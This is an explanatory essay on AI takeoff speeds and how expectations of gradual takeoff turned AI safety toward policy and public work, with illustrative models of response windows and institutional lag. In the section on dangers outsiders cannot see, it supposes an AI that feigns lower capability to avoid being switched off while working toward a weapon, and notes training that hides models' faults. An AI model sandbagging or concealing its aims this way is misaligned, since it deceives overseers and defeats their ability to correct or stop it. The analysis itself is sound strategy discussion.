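# Why gradual AI takeoff made governments and public opinion matter to AI safety strategy

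## Takeoff, timelines and the turn to governance

In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Researchers have argued about its speed since at least 2008, and the answer matters for strategy because speed affects who can act. If takeoff lasts days and happens inside one laboratory, the outcome depends on what the people there prepared beforehand. If it lasts years and weaker AI visibly changes the world first, legislatures, regulators and voters may have time to respond, so informing and persuading them may be worth the effort. Early writers on AI risk mostly planned for a fast takeoff, but many strategists now expect a gradual one. The field has moved people and money into policy work and public communication since about 2016, and especially since 2023.

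### Three measures of takeoff speed

The best-known classification of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, he measures takeoff from when a machine matches the general intellectual ability of a representative human adult to when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity (Bostrom, 2014). A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

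Bostrom also considered how much time each takeoff speed would leave for a political response. A slow takeoff gives people time to try one approach after another, train experts, mount grassroots campaigns and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff gives them time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. In a fast takeoff, the outcome may be decided before anyone notices anything. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was unlikely.

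In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, based on the economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years. That is growth of just under 3 percent a year, compared with about 19 percent for doubling in four years and 100 percent for doubling in one.

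The word "slow" is therefore misleading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) describes even Christiano's slow takeoff as extremely rapid by historical standards. Bostrom would class it as moderate, since the whole transition could take only a few years. Alexander also calls the term misleading in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten). "Gradual takeoff" is a better name for a takeoff that lasts years and follows a period in which weaker AI has already visibly changed the world.

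A third measure uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of these tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

These definitions of takeoff measure different things. Davidson's takeoff is largely over when Bostrom's begins, because AI that can do every cognitive task is already at or above the human baseline where Bostrom starts measuring. A forecaster could therefore expect takeoff to last several years by Davidson's measure and a few weeks by Bostrom's without contradiction. Christiano's measure follows the economy, which may lag behind the technology. Sarma and colleagues note that the economic and capability measures diverge if AI improves quickly inside laboratories before anyone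 deploys it. Regulation could have the same effect, since a government may take years to allow self-driving cars on the road, while a system can be dangerous without government approval. This difference matters a lot to outsiders because they can react only to changes they can see.

More recent work tends to define takeoff by milestones in AI research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models it as the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In that model, takeoff lasts 18 months if a laboratory goes at full speed. No definition is generally accepted, and the research group AI Impacts calls the criteria for saying that takeoff has happened "generally ambiguous".

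### Speed and timelines

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a given level, whereas takeoff speed concerns how long takeoff lasts once it begins. Bostrom distinguished the two because someone might expect machines to take a very long time to reach the human baseline, or have no view on when they will, and still be confident that progress beyond it would be very rapid. Conversely, Sarma and colleagues point out that even aggressive forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, may be consistent with gradual takeoff.

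| | Short timelines: human-level AI within a few years | Long timelines: human-level AI decades away |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** (days to months) | Little time to prepare and almost none to react | Decades to prepare, without knowing what the systems will look like, then almost no time to react |
| **Gradual takeoff** (years) | Visible upheaval begins soon and goes on for years; governments work mostly with the laws and agencies they have | Decades to prepare, then years of visible change in which to correct mistakes |

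The rows and columns are not fully independent under Christiano's test. If superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is only a few years away, the economy has little time to complete a four-year doubling first. Someone with very short timelines may therefore expect a takeoff that counts as fast under this test, even if they expect AI itself to improve steadily.

### The fast local picture

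In the older account of AI risk, takeoff would be both fast and local. A single project would leave the rest of the world behind within days or months, with little outward sign beforehand. The main proponent of this view was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The economist Robin Hanson argued against it, first on a blog in late 2008 and then in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and no single moment is decisive.

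The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* records Yudkowsky describing "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In his scenario, a small programming team, much like the amateurish ones of the day, has some deep insights and combines them with what other scientists have published. In its basement, the team builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next, which leads to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky guessed that the field lacked about ten major insights.

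The case for a single winner rested on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human brains, yet chimpanzees take no part in science or the economy, so a small change in brain design seems to have carried humans over a threshold and left their nearest relatives unable to compete. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to cross a similar threshold while everyone else still relied on human minds, which nobody can edit. Speed would widen the lead, since a mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a subjective year in 31 seconds.

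Christiano, who took over Hanson's side of the dispute, answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a large unused ability. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness and would soon find easy gains of that size. Whoever can build a powerful system could probably have built a somewhat worse one earlier, and the worse one would already have mattered. Yudkowsky offered the atomic bomb as a counterexample, since no slightly weaker version came before it. According to Alexander, Christiano still gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so his disagreement with Yudkowsky is more a matter of degree than the labels suggest.

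Governments hardly appear in the basement story. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when a government tries to develop AI. He thought the problem needed a few very able researchers with freedom to explore, and that more staff or computers would not solve it, though he said this might change over the following decades. It has changed, and *Agreements Have a Clock* now models compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, as the main input of a frontier laboratory. A large data centre is harder to hide than a basement project.

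A second part of the older picture concerned warning. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky (MIRI, 13 October 2017), opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and five of the eight groups did nothing. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back mainly for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

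The essay argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because every sign of it will be open to dispute and even insiders misjudge how close a breakthrough is. In 1901, two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Surveys were no better a guide. Machine-learning researchers gave a median of 121 years when asked about automating every occupation, but 44 years when asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply. Grace (2021) restates the thesis as the claim that no development will prove the danger so clearly that everyone knows it is socially acceptable to be alarmed. In the passage reprinted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, Yudkowsky warned that people who wait for such a signal will, in the average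 case, not act until it is essentially too late.

The essay concerns whether anyone can tell that AGI is near, which is a question about timelines more than takeoff. But if takeoff is also fast and local, governments and publics have nothing to do, because they see no agreed danger until it starts and then have no time to act. Alexander concludes that researchers must have the whole theory of safe AI ready beforehand, without any chance to test it on nearly human systems, and that the team that builds the first such AI can then do everything right without lobbying any government. Bostrom saw slightly more scope for government action. An intelligence agency that took the prospect seriously might watch the leading projects, and its government might nationalise one or shut it down before takeoff began.

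Some people worked on fast takeoff without thinking it the most likely case. In August 2014, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord gave another reason to focus on it. They argued that in a slow takeoff, concern would spread through society and perhaps multiply the work on safety by hundreds. A few researchers acting early would therefore make more difference in a fast takeoff, where no such help would come. Cotton-Barratt and Ord judged that the field had absorbed this point and "sensibly focused" on fast scenarios. On that view, a slow takeoff would bring public attention by itself, and few people needed to work for it in advance.

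### The governance turn

AI governance covers the norms, laws, institutions and politics that affect how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. Within AI safety, it began as a small research specialty around 2016, when a few scholars, many of them at Oxford, asked what governments would need to do about AI that exceeded human ability. Most AI safety effort still went into technical research. The balance shifted in 2023, when governments began to ask for advice, funders and new organisations moved into policy, and researchers who had avoided publicity started to address voters and politicians directly.

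- 2016: Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn write the first version of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, which appears in a book in 2020.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter that asks laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months.
- May 2023: hundreds of scientists and executives, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
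- October 2023: US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- November 2023: the British government hosts an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.
- January 2024: MIRI, until then a technical research institute, announces that it will put policy and public communication first.

The May 2023 statement counts against part of the fire-alarm thesis. Worry about AI had become respectable enough for industry leaders to sign the statement well before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. The rest of the thesis still held, because those leaders did not agree on how near AGI was or on what to do.

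This history raises the questions of whether a gradual takeoff makes policy and public work more valuable, and whether belief in a gradual takeoff caused the turn to governance. These need separate answers because the argument for policy and public work could be sound even if it persuaded nobody, and the movement could have changed course mostly for other reasons.

Alexander concluded that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering governments and companies. But Bostrom expected that better solutions would emerge during a slow takeoff and make most earlier preparations obsolete, which could apply to laws as much as to technical designs. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also raises the possibility that during a gradual takeoff, researchers will take each small step without reassessing the risk, whereas a single project with an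 obvious danger might be easier to halt.

The dates only loosely fit the argument that expecting a gradual takeoff caused the turn to governance. Governance research was under way by 2016, two years before Christiano published his test. The large shift came five years after the test, within months of ChatGPT's release, when many in the field were also shortening their timelines.

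## The argument that a longer takeoff gives governments and publics time to act

The case for policy and public work under a gradual takeoff has five premises:

1. Weaker AI that visibly changes the world arrives years before AI that could cause a catastrophe.
2. People outside the laboratories see what the weaker AI does and become concerned.
3. Governments can turn that concern into working measures before the dangerous AI arrives.
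4. Those measures change the outcome.
5. Work done in advance makes the measures come sooner or work better.

Only the first premise is a forecast about technology. The rest concern how people and institutions behave, and someone who expects a gradual takeoff may still doubt them. The last premise is easy to overlook, but without it the argument would imply only that governments will deal with AI when the time comes, and would give nobody a reason to work on the problem now.

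### Who made the argument

In 2018, Christiano wrote that the dispute over takeoff speed was mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He imagined people pursuing their strategies in a world where "everything is already going crazy", while those who expected a fast takeoff imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive advantage. Christiano thought a slow takeoff would give policymakers time to understand AI and respond to it. He also warned that the whole process would take only a few years, so people could easily mishandle it unless they prepared.

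In Astral Codex Ten in 2022, Alexander advised people who expect a slow takeoff to work on steering governments and companies and to spend less effort perfecting technical details in advance. He did not expect the steering to be easy. With power spread across states and large corporations, he thought there would be many chances to influence events but nobody in control of them.

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published a version of the argument that concerns research priorities and has little to do with governments. In a fast takeoff, he reasoned, the danger of AI seizing control never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about it will do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. In a slow takeoff, many of the same faults appear first in weaker commercial systems, and many more industry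 researchers work on them. Early researchers should then look for the problems that industry will leave unsolved. For example, Shlegeris had come to think that companies would obviously use existing AI to help judge the answers of newer AI. An early researcher adds little by proposing this and more by working out where it fails. The same reasoning applies to policy, where an early advocate adds most by working on what officials would otherwise neglect.

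In 2023 Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI risk, argued that many stories of AI catastrophe depend on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which society either fails to see the danger or does little about it. In one such story, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as fast as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that these deaths would frighten people more than an oil spill, because they would come from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. People understand oil spills, he argued, and do not expect each one to lead to something worse. Barnett thought events that year had strengthened this objection, because the American executive order, the British summit and the scientists' statement on extinction had all come while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy.

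Those events are good evidence that people notice, but weaker evidence that governments can act in time, because a summit or an open letter does not require a lab to do anything.

### A model of the window and the lag

Whether governments can act in time depends on two durations. The response window, W, runs from when AI's dangers become visible to outsiders until outside action no longer helps. The institutional lag, L, is the time a government takes to put a measure in force after noticing a problem. In the simplest model, policy helps only if W is greater than L. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

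Suppose that a government starting from nothing has a lag, L, of three years, and that preparation, such as drafting laws in advance and hiring staff who understand AI, cuts this to two. If the time available, W, is equally likely to take any value between a and b years, and L lies between them, the chance of acting in time is (b − L)/(b − a).

| Response window | Chance of acting in time, L = 3 years | Chance of acting in time, L = 2 years | Gain from preparation |
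|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 3 years | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Between 1 and 6 years | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Between 5 and 20 years | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gain from preparation always equals the probability that W falls between two and three years, because a prepared government needs two years to act and an unprepared one needs three. Preparation is therefore worth most at intermediate takeoff speeds. Alexander's rule that slower takeoff means more work on steering governments holds as the expected window grows from weeks to a few years. Beyond that, in this model, slower takeoff makes such work less valuable, because a government with a decade to react has enough time without preparation.

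Uncertainty about takeoff speed weakens the case for preparation but doesn't remove it. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the window lasts only a few weeks, which is Christiano's probability for a fast takeoff, and that it otherwise lasts between one and six years. Preparation then raises the chance of acting in time from 40% to 53%.

Adding a year to the window has the same effect as cutting a year from the lag, so anything that slows takeoff also counts as policy work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached a similar view in 2014. Their advice to focus on fast takeoff applied only to technical research. They called it a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy, because the strategy may change how likely one is. Their example was AI modelled closely on the brain, which safety researchers disliked because its workings would be hard to understand. But that might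 also make it worse at improving itself quickly, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought could be a reason to prefer it.

Most proposals for preparation address the lag. *Radical Optionality*, for instance, recommends that governments prepare to regulate by building strong agencies, giving them flexible powers and making sure they can get information from developers. It argues that these steps would place only a negligible burden on AI companies and would be useful across many possible futures, including ones that nobody has foreseen.

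Anthropic took a similar approach. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), its head, Dario Amodei, explained why the company had asked for so little at first. He wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses", meaning a data centre full of systems cleverer than people. Yet in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and he thought a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed measures that would "tee up a fast reaction in the future", such as laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests.

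By 2026 Amodei thought it was time for binding rules. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had shown that AI posed real risks to banks and infrastructure. Amodei wanted the most powerful models to undergo compulsory outside testing, and government to have the power to block their release. He saw officials becoming more willing to act, but worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. A delay of a year would cancel the whole benefit of preparation in the example above.

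Governments that act quickly also give up some of their usual ways of learning. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a transition in which AI speeds up research so much that there is no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Governments would then have to get a first law nearly right, which makes working out its content in advance more valuable but also harder.

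The model treats W and L as independent, but they may not be. A frightening incident could make a legislature move faster than usual, but disruption could also slow it down. Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that AI able to replace remote workers could displace much of the white-collar workforce in rich countries and upset politics so badly that sound, forward-looking policy becomes unlikely. If so, the lag would grow just as the window opened, because the visible change that is supposed to prompt governments to act would also make them less able to act well.

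### Dangers that outsiders cannot see

Even if takeoff lasts several years, governments and publics may have less time than that to respond, because they can act only once they can see the danger. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's doubts about this with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. In the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about progress on a benchmark, and in the year it rises from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. The rate of progress is the same throughout, but most people would notice only the last step.

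An AI might also hide what it can do. Suppose its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it thinks people would switch it off if they learned how close it was, its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for a year, and governments would see what looked like a slowdown.

Developers could produce a similar result without any plotting by the AI. In the comments on Shlegeris's argument, one critic accepted that many alignment problems would appear early but denied that this would make the danger more obvious, arguing that developers by default train their systems in ways that conceal problems. A standard method is to have people rate a model's answers and then reward it for the kinds they like. This removes only the faults that the raters notice. Customers can't tell concealed problems from absent ones,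 so they buy the systems whose problems are best hidden.

The answer in that discussion was that people notice more than this. Many machine-learning researchers already thought that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way that users disliked, and they knew this partly from using it. Once AI was widely used, people would have similar experience with slightly misaligned systems, and small catastrophes would be stronger evidence of the problem. Many people had also become more worried over the previous five years just from watching AI become clever, even though they would never have said that it couldn't.

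The critic replied that the Facebook example supported the objection. Users complained about the feed, so the company changed what it measured. But complaints only remove faults that people notice and trace back to the system, so other faults survive. Fixing a visible fault can also create a hidden one. When Facebook promoted official sources to fight misinformation, the critic said, any error those sources shared became harder to detect.

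This objection is strongest for a model's aims, which its behaviour may not reveal, and weaker for its abilities. People can test whether a model finds security flaws, and they notice when it takes over their work. Amodei's account of 2026 fits this pattern, since the danger of hacking changed policymakers' minds, while he still described serious risks from AI acting on its own as possibly coming soon. Governments may therefore have years to act on some dangers and almost no time to act on others. They could respond well to the visible dangers and still miss the one that most worried early writers on AI risk.

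Barnett expected regulators to deal with deception too. He predicted that researchers would deliberately build small deceptive models to show how hard they are to catch, and that officials would adapt as this evidence accumulated. In 2023 he estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He did not claim that the required tests would be foolproof. A rule adopted in 2034 would also fit his forecast, but it would be too late if the dangerous systems arrived in 2030.

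Seeing capable AI does not make everyone concerned. According to *Not all short timelines are created equal*, many people who do not worry much about extinction now expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. They see a slow takeoff as a reason to worry less. The argument for policy work depends on a takeoff slow enough for governments to act but fast enough for voters to care. People who agree about the technology can still disagree about which speeds meet both conditions.

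### What uses up the extra time

Safety research may take longer than takeoff. Another reply to Shlegeris argued that if takeoff lasts N years and the research needs N + 1, the result is bad however large N is. Hiring more researchers does not fully solve this, because some results depend on earlier ones and some ideas take decades to win acceptance, as evolution and plate tectonics did. Everyone with enough computing power to build dangerous AI would also have to understand and apply the solution.

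A law can depend on research in the same way. A requirement to test models for hidden aims has no effect until someone invents a test that works. Suppose this takes two years and officials cannot start drafting until it is done. The total lag is then five years without political preparation and four with it. For a window of between one and six years, preparation raises the chance of acting in time from 0.2 to 0.4. The gain is the same as before, but success is much less likely. For a window of between six months and three years, political preparation does not help unless somebody does the research earlier. Early technical work therefore still matters in a gradual takeoff, because some policy depends on it.

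A longer takeoff also gives competitors time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected companies to license copies of their AI for many uses while rivals brought their own systems up to the same level. They thought the existing balance of power would then be more likely to survive for a while, and that a single treacherous system or failure would do less damage. But they were unsure whether a world with many powerful AI systems would be better overall.

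When there are more developers, regulators have more parties to monitor, and more of those parties can gain by breaking a rule. Commercial pressure to release an unsafe model also grows when several companies are closely matched. One participant in the online debate about OpenAI's strategy thought this pressure outweighed the better governance that early warnings might bring, and tentatively ranked long timelines with a fast takeoff as the safest combination. Researchers would then have time to solve the technical problem before takeoff, and developers would have little time to race once it began.

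Competition between developers is a real drawback of a longer takeoff, but a fast takeoff does not reliably avoid it. Several laboratories can race for years before takeoff begins, as they have done. A fast takeoff removes only the competition after that point, by leaving everything to whichever developer gets there first. People who distrust all the leading developers have less reason to see that as an advantage.

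### If governments respond without being pushed

Barnett's evidence that people pay attention could also weaken the case for advocacy. He thought the timing of the 2023 events showed that impressive language models had done more to cause them than any special effort by the effective altruism movement, whose members had funded and staffed much of AI safety. If governments respond on their own to visible AI, campaigning for them to act adds little.

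Barnett therefore advised people to work on the quality of regulation. Legislators can easily write a bad law about a technology they do not understand, and his example was the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with bipartisan support to stop copyright infringement. The act made it illegal to bypass digital locks even for people who infringed no copyright, and critics say this discouraged cryptography research around the world. Barnett preferred cautious policymaking guided by experts to broad public advocacy. He also wanted people to look for problems that officials would probably neglect, such as the values of AI systems drifting over the long term.

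The model can include quality as the probability q that a timely measure works. The chance of success is the probability that the window W exceeds the lag L, multiplied by q. If the window is equally likely to be any length between one and six years, the lag is three years and q is one half, the chance of success is 0.30. Cutting the lag by a year raises it to 0.40, and so does raising q to two thirds. If the lag would have fallen to two years anyway, a campaign for speed achieves nothing, but work on quality still helps. Better quality doesn't help if the window is shorter than the lag, because the measure comes too late.

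Which kind of work matters more therefore depends on how governments behave when nobody presses them, and Amodei's account is less encouraging than Barnett's. Amodei recalled that it had been hard to move most policymakers beyond a laissez-faire attitude because they judged AI by what it could do at the time. In 2026 he still called the policy apparatus "slow and rickety." He has an interest in the matter, since he heads an AI company that lobbies for particular laws. But he and Barnett could both be right, because he was describing Congress and Barnett was mostly describing attention. Officials may quickly become interested in AI and then take years to pass a law, in which case public pressure is most useful for advancing particular bills.

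OpenAI's *AI policy window* similarly warns that policymakers face a "closing window" in which to establish lasting safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it.

### The case for short timelines with a slow takeoff

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 statement by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that it might be worth reaching takeoff sooner to have more time during it. A gradual transition, Altman wrote, gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place. He reported that many at the company considered short timelines with slow takeoff "the safest quadrant" of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. OpenAI therefore planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from their use.

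The argument relies on the idea of a compute overhang, a stock of computing power much larger than current AI systems use. If researchers discover how to build AGI while such a stock exists, they can scale it up very quickly. Chips get cheaper and more plentiful each year, so a long wait for AGI might lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

Two writers outside OpenAI made the strongest case they could for this view, which they did not fully accept, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023). They agreed that long timelines would be better if takeoff were equally slow either way, but thought a slow takeoff might be more likely if it came early. At the time there were only a few leading laboratories, all Western and most openly concerned about safety, so they might manage to coordinate a slowdown. AI development also needed so much computing power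 that everyone could see who was doing it.

The writers then argued that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because safety researchers can study the powerful systems directly. Regulators also usually respond to things that already exist, and they need time to draft and approve a measure. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* argues that if the form AGI takes will surprise everyone, most useful alignment work will happen in the last few years before AGI anyway, so it matters less whether those years come early or late.

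One reader estimated that a six-month pause now would leave about three months less during takeoff, because hardware would keep improving during the pause and only progress in algorithms would stop. On that estimate, hurrying is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another reader thought that for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months before it.

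The trade looks worse for governments, because they use the earlier months to prepare. If each extra month of response window means losing two earlier months, an extra year means losing two years of preparation. If those two years would have cut the lag from three years to two, the extra year only makes up for the longer lag, and the chance of acting in time is the same as without the hurry.

Critics also doubted that developers could choose a slow takeoff at all. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* replied that the speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies can more easily make takeoff start sooner than make it last longer. Another reader estimated humanity's chance of survival under two scenarios. If the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, the chance might be 1 percent if companies hold back and zero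 if they hurry. If overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, hurrying might raise the chance from 5 percent to 50. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the average chance is 25 percent if companies hurry and 3 percent if they hold back. Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed increase to 50 percent, for which the reader gave no evidence.

The claim about overhangs is disputed too. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the OpenAI statement, one reader pointed out that companies in 2023 could still spend much more on computing, so the overhang would be large if AGI arrived before they had done so. Similarly, in the model from *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, further investment makes takeoff significantly faster if takeoff starts before investment reaches its maximum, as it probably would with short timelines.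 Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also expects takeoff to be slower if AI research is fully automated in 2045 rather than sooner, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's argument requires.

OpenAI's conduct raised further doubts. Some readers thought the release of ChatGPT had intensified the race between laboratories and so damaged the coordination the plan relied on. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* noted that even 1 percent of that sum would nearly double annual spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would increase the overhang that Altman had given as a reason to hurry.

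The plan also relied on OpenAI slowing down when the danger became clear. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the company to an oil producer that promises to act on climate change at some unspecified time, and asked whether it would keep waiting for a final proof that never comes. This is Yudkowsky's fire-alarm problem applied to a developer. If training hides the most serious faults, the evidence meant to trigger the slowdown may be missing.

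In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later came to expect gradual progress and decided that it had been too cautious because it had expected AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, saying the staged release of GPT-2 was already gradual and was sensible given what people knew then. A forecast of gradual takeoff can thus support faster releases as well as stronger regulation, depending on whether people expect governments to use the extra time to act or think it makes government action less necessary.

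## Estimates of how long the response window is

Nobody has measured the response window directly. Forecasters estimate how long AI will take to cross some range of ability, and evaluators measure how fast it is improving now. Neither figure shows when outsiders will notice the danger or when it will be too late for them to act, so a short takeoff can have a long response window, or vice versa.

### Davidson's model of 2023

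Davidson's model measures takeoff from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm reaches the same performance with half the operations, each operation counts double. Davidson assumes that systems with more effective compute are more capable, so the model leaves out the case MIRI stressed, in which somebody finds a new kind of AI that does far more with the same chips.

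Davidson first guessed how much effective compute an AI would need to do every cognitive task as well as a professional. His central figure was 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms, and he guessed that an AI able to do 20 percent of tasks would need about 10,000 times less. The length of takeoff depends heavily on this gap, and the evidence about it is thin. The gap could be small, because human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, which would correspond to roughly ten times as much training. But AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it might automate a fifth of them long before the rest. Davidson pointed out that people may already have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, with machines that were far from able to do all of them.

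The rest of the model concerns how fast AI crosses the gap. Effective compute grows as companies spend more on training and as chips and algorithms improve. Spending jumps once investors see what AI can earn. AI also does a growing share of the research itself. Davidson expected AI to be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it could do 20 percent of tasks in the economy. In his simulations, this feedback made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. But progress slows as researchers use up the easy discoveries, and extra research labour helps less when chips are scarce.

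The central estimate was that takeoff would last about three years. Davidson expected AI far beyond human ability less than a year after that, unless people chose to go slower, because a company that can train such a system can also run many copies of it. Suppose training takes 10^32 operations over four months, or about ten million seconds. The hardware then performs 10^25 operations a second. If each copy needs 10^16, a tenth of the hardware can run 100 million copies. Davidson roughly guessed that doubling the efficiency of AI software would by then take four million years of human research. The copies could do that research within about a month if they could all work in parallel.

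Davidson called his probabilities unstable, and they change a lot with the assumptions.

| Length of takeoff | Central assumptions | If full automation needs only about 10^31 operations | Counting only tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

If the response window were as long as takeoff, a government that took three years to respond would act in time in half of cases under the central assumptions and in 30 percent under the lower training requirement.

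These figures describe AI's capabilities, but outsiders mostly react to how AI is used in practice. Davidson expected that, if the systems were safe, companies would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent, because firms adopt technology slowly and workers resist. He also gave a 15 percent chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it became able to disempower humanity. In that case, governments would get little warning from AI's economic effects.

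### Continuous does not mean slow

To cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years, effective compute must grow about 22-fold a year. AI was already progressing at close to that pace by 2025. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these raise effective compute more than tenfold a year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, added perhaps another factor of three. At a steady tenfold a year, AI would cross Davidson's gap in four years, and at a steady thirtyfold, in under three.

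Christiano argues that a slightly worse system would precede any powerful one. This supports the view that AI progress will be continuous, but it does not show whether the weaker system would come two years earlier or two weeks. A legislature needs two years to respond, so evidence against sudden jumps only weakly supports policy work unless progress is also slow.

The curve could get steeper once AI can do all AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025) considered this scenario in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assuming the supply of chips stays fixed. Better software gives a company more and better automated researchers, who improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles.

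Suppose the automated workforce doubles whenever the software does, and the first doubling takes six months. If returns equal one, every later doubling also takes six months. If they equal two, each doubling takes about 70 percent as long as the one before, and the whole series would fit into 21 months if nothing else slowed it. If they equal one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows. Eth and Davidson judged from past data that returns were probably above one, so the first fully automated researchers might produce dramatically better AI within months. Experiments still need chips, and training runs can take months, but they thought more efficient algorithms could ease both limits.

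### AI 2027 and its revisions

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used a similar feedback loop in *AI 2027*, a dated scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. They later noted that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

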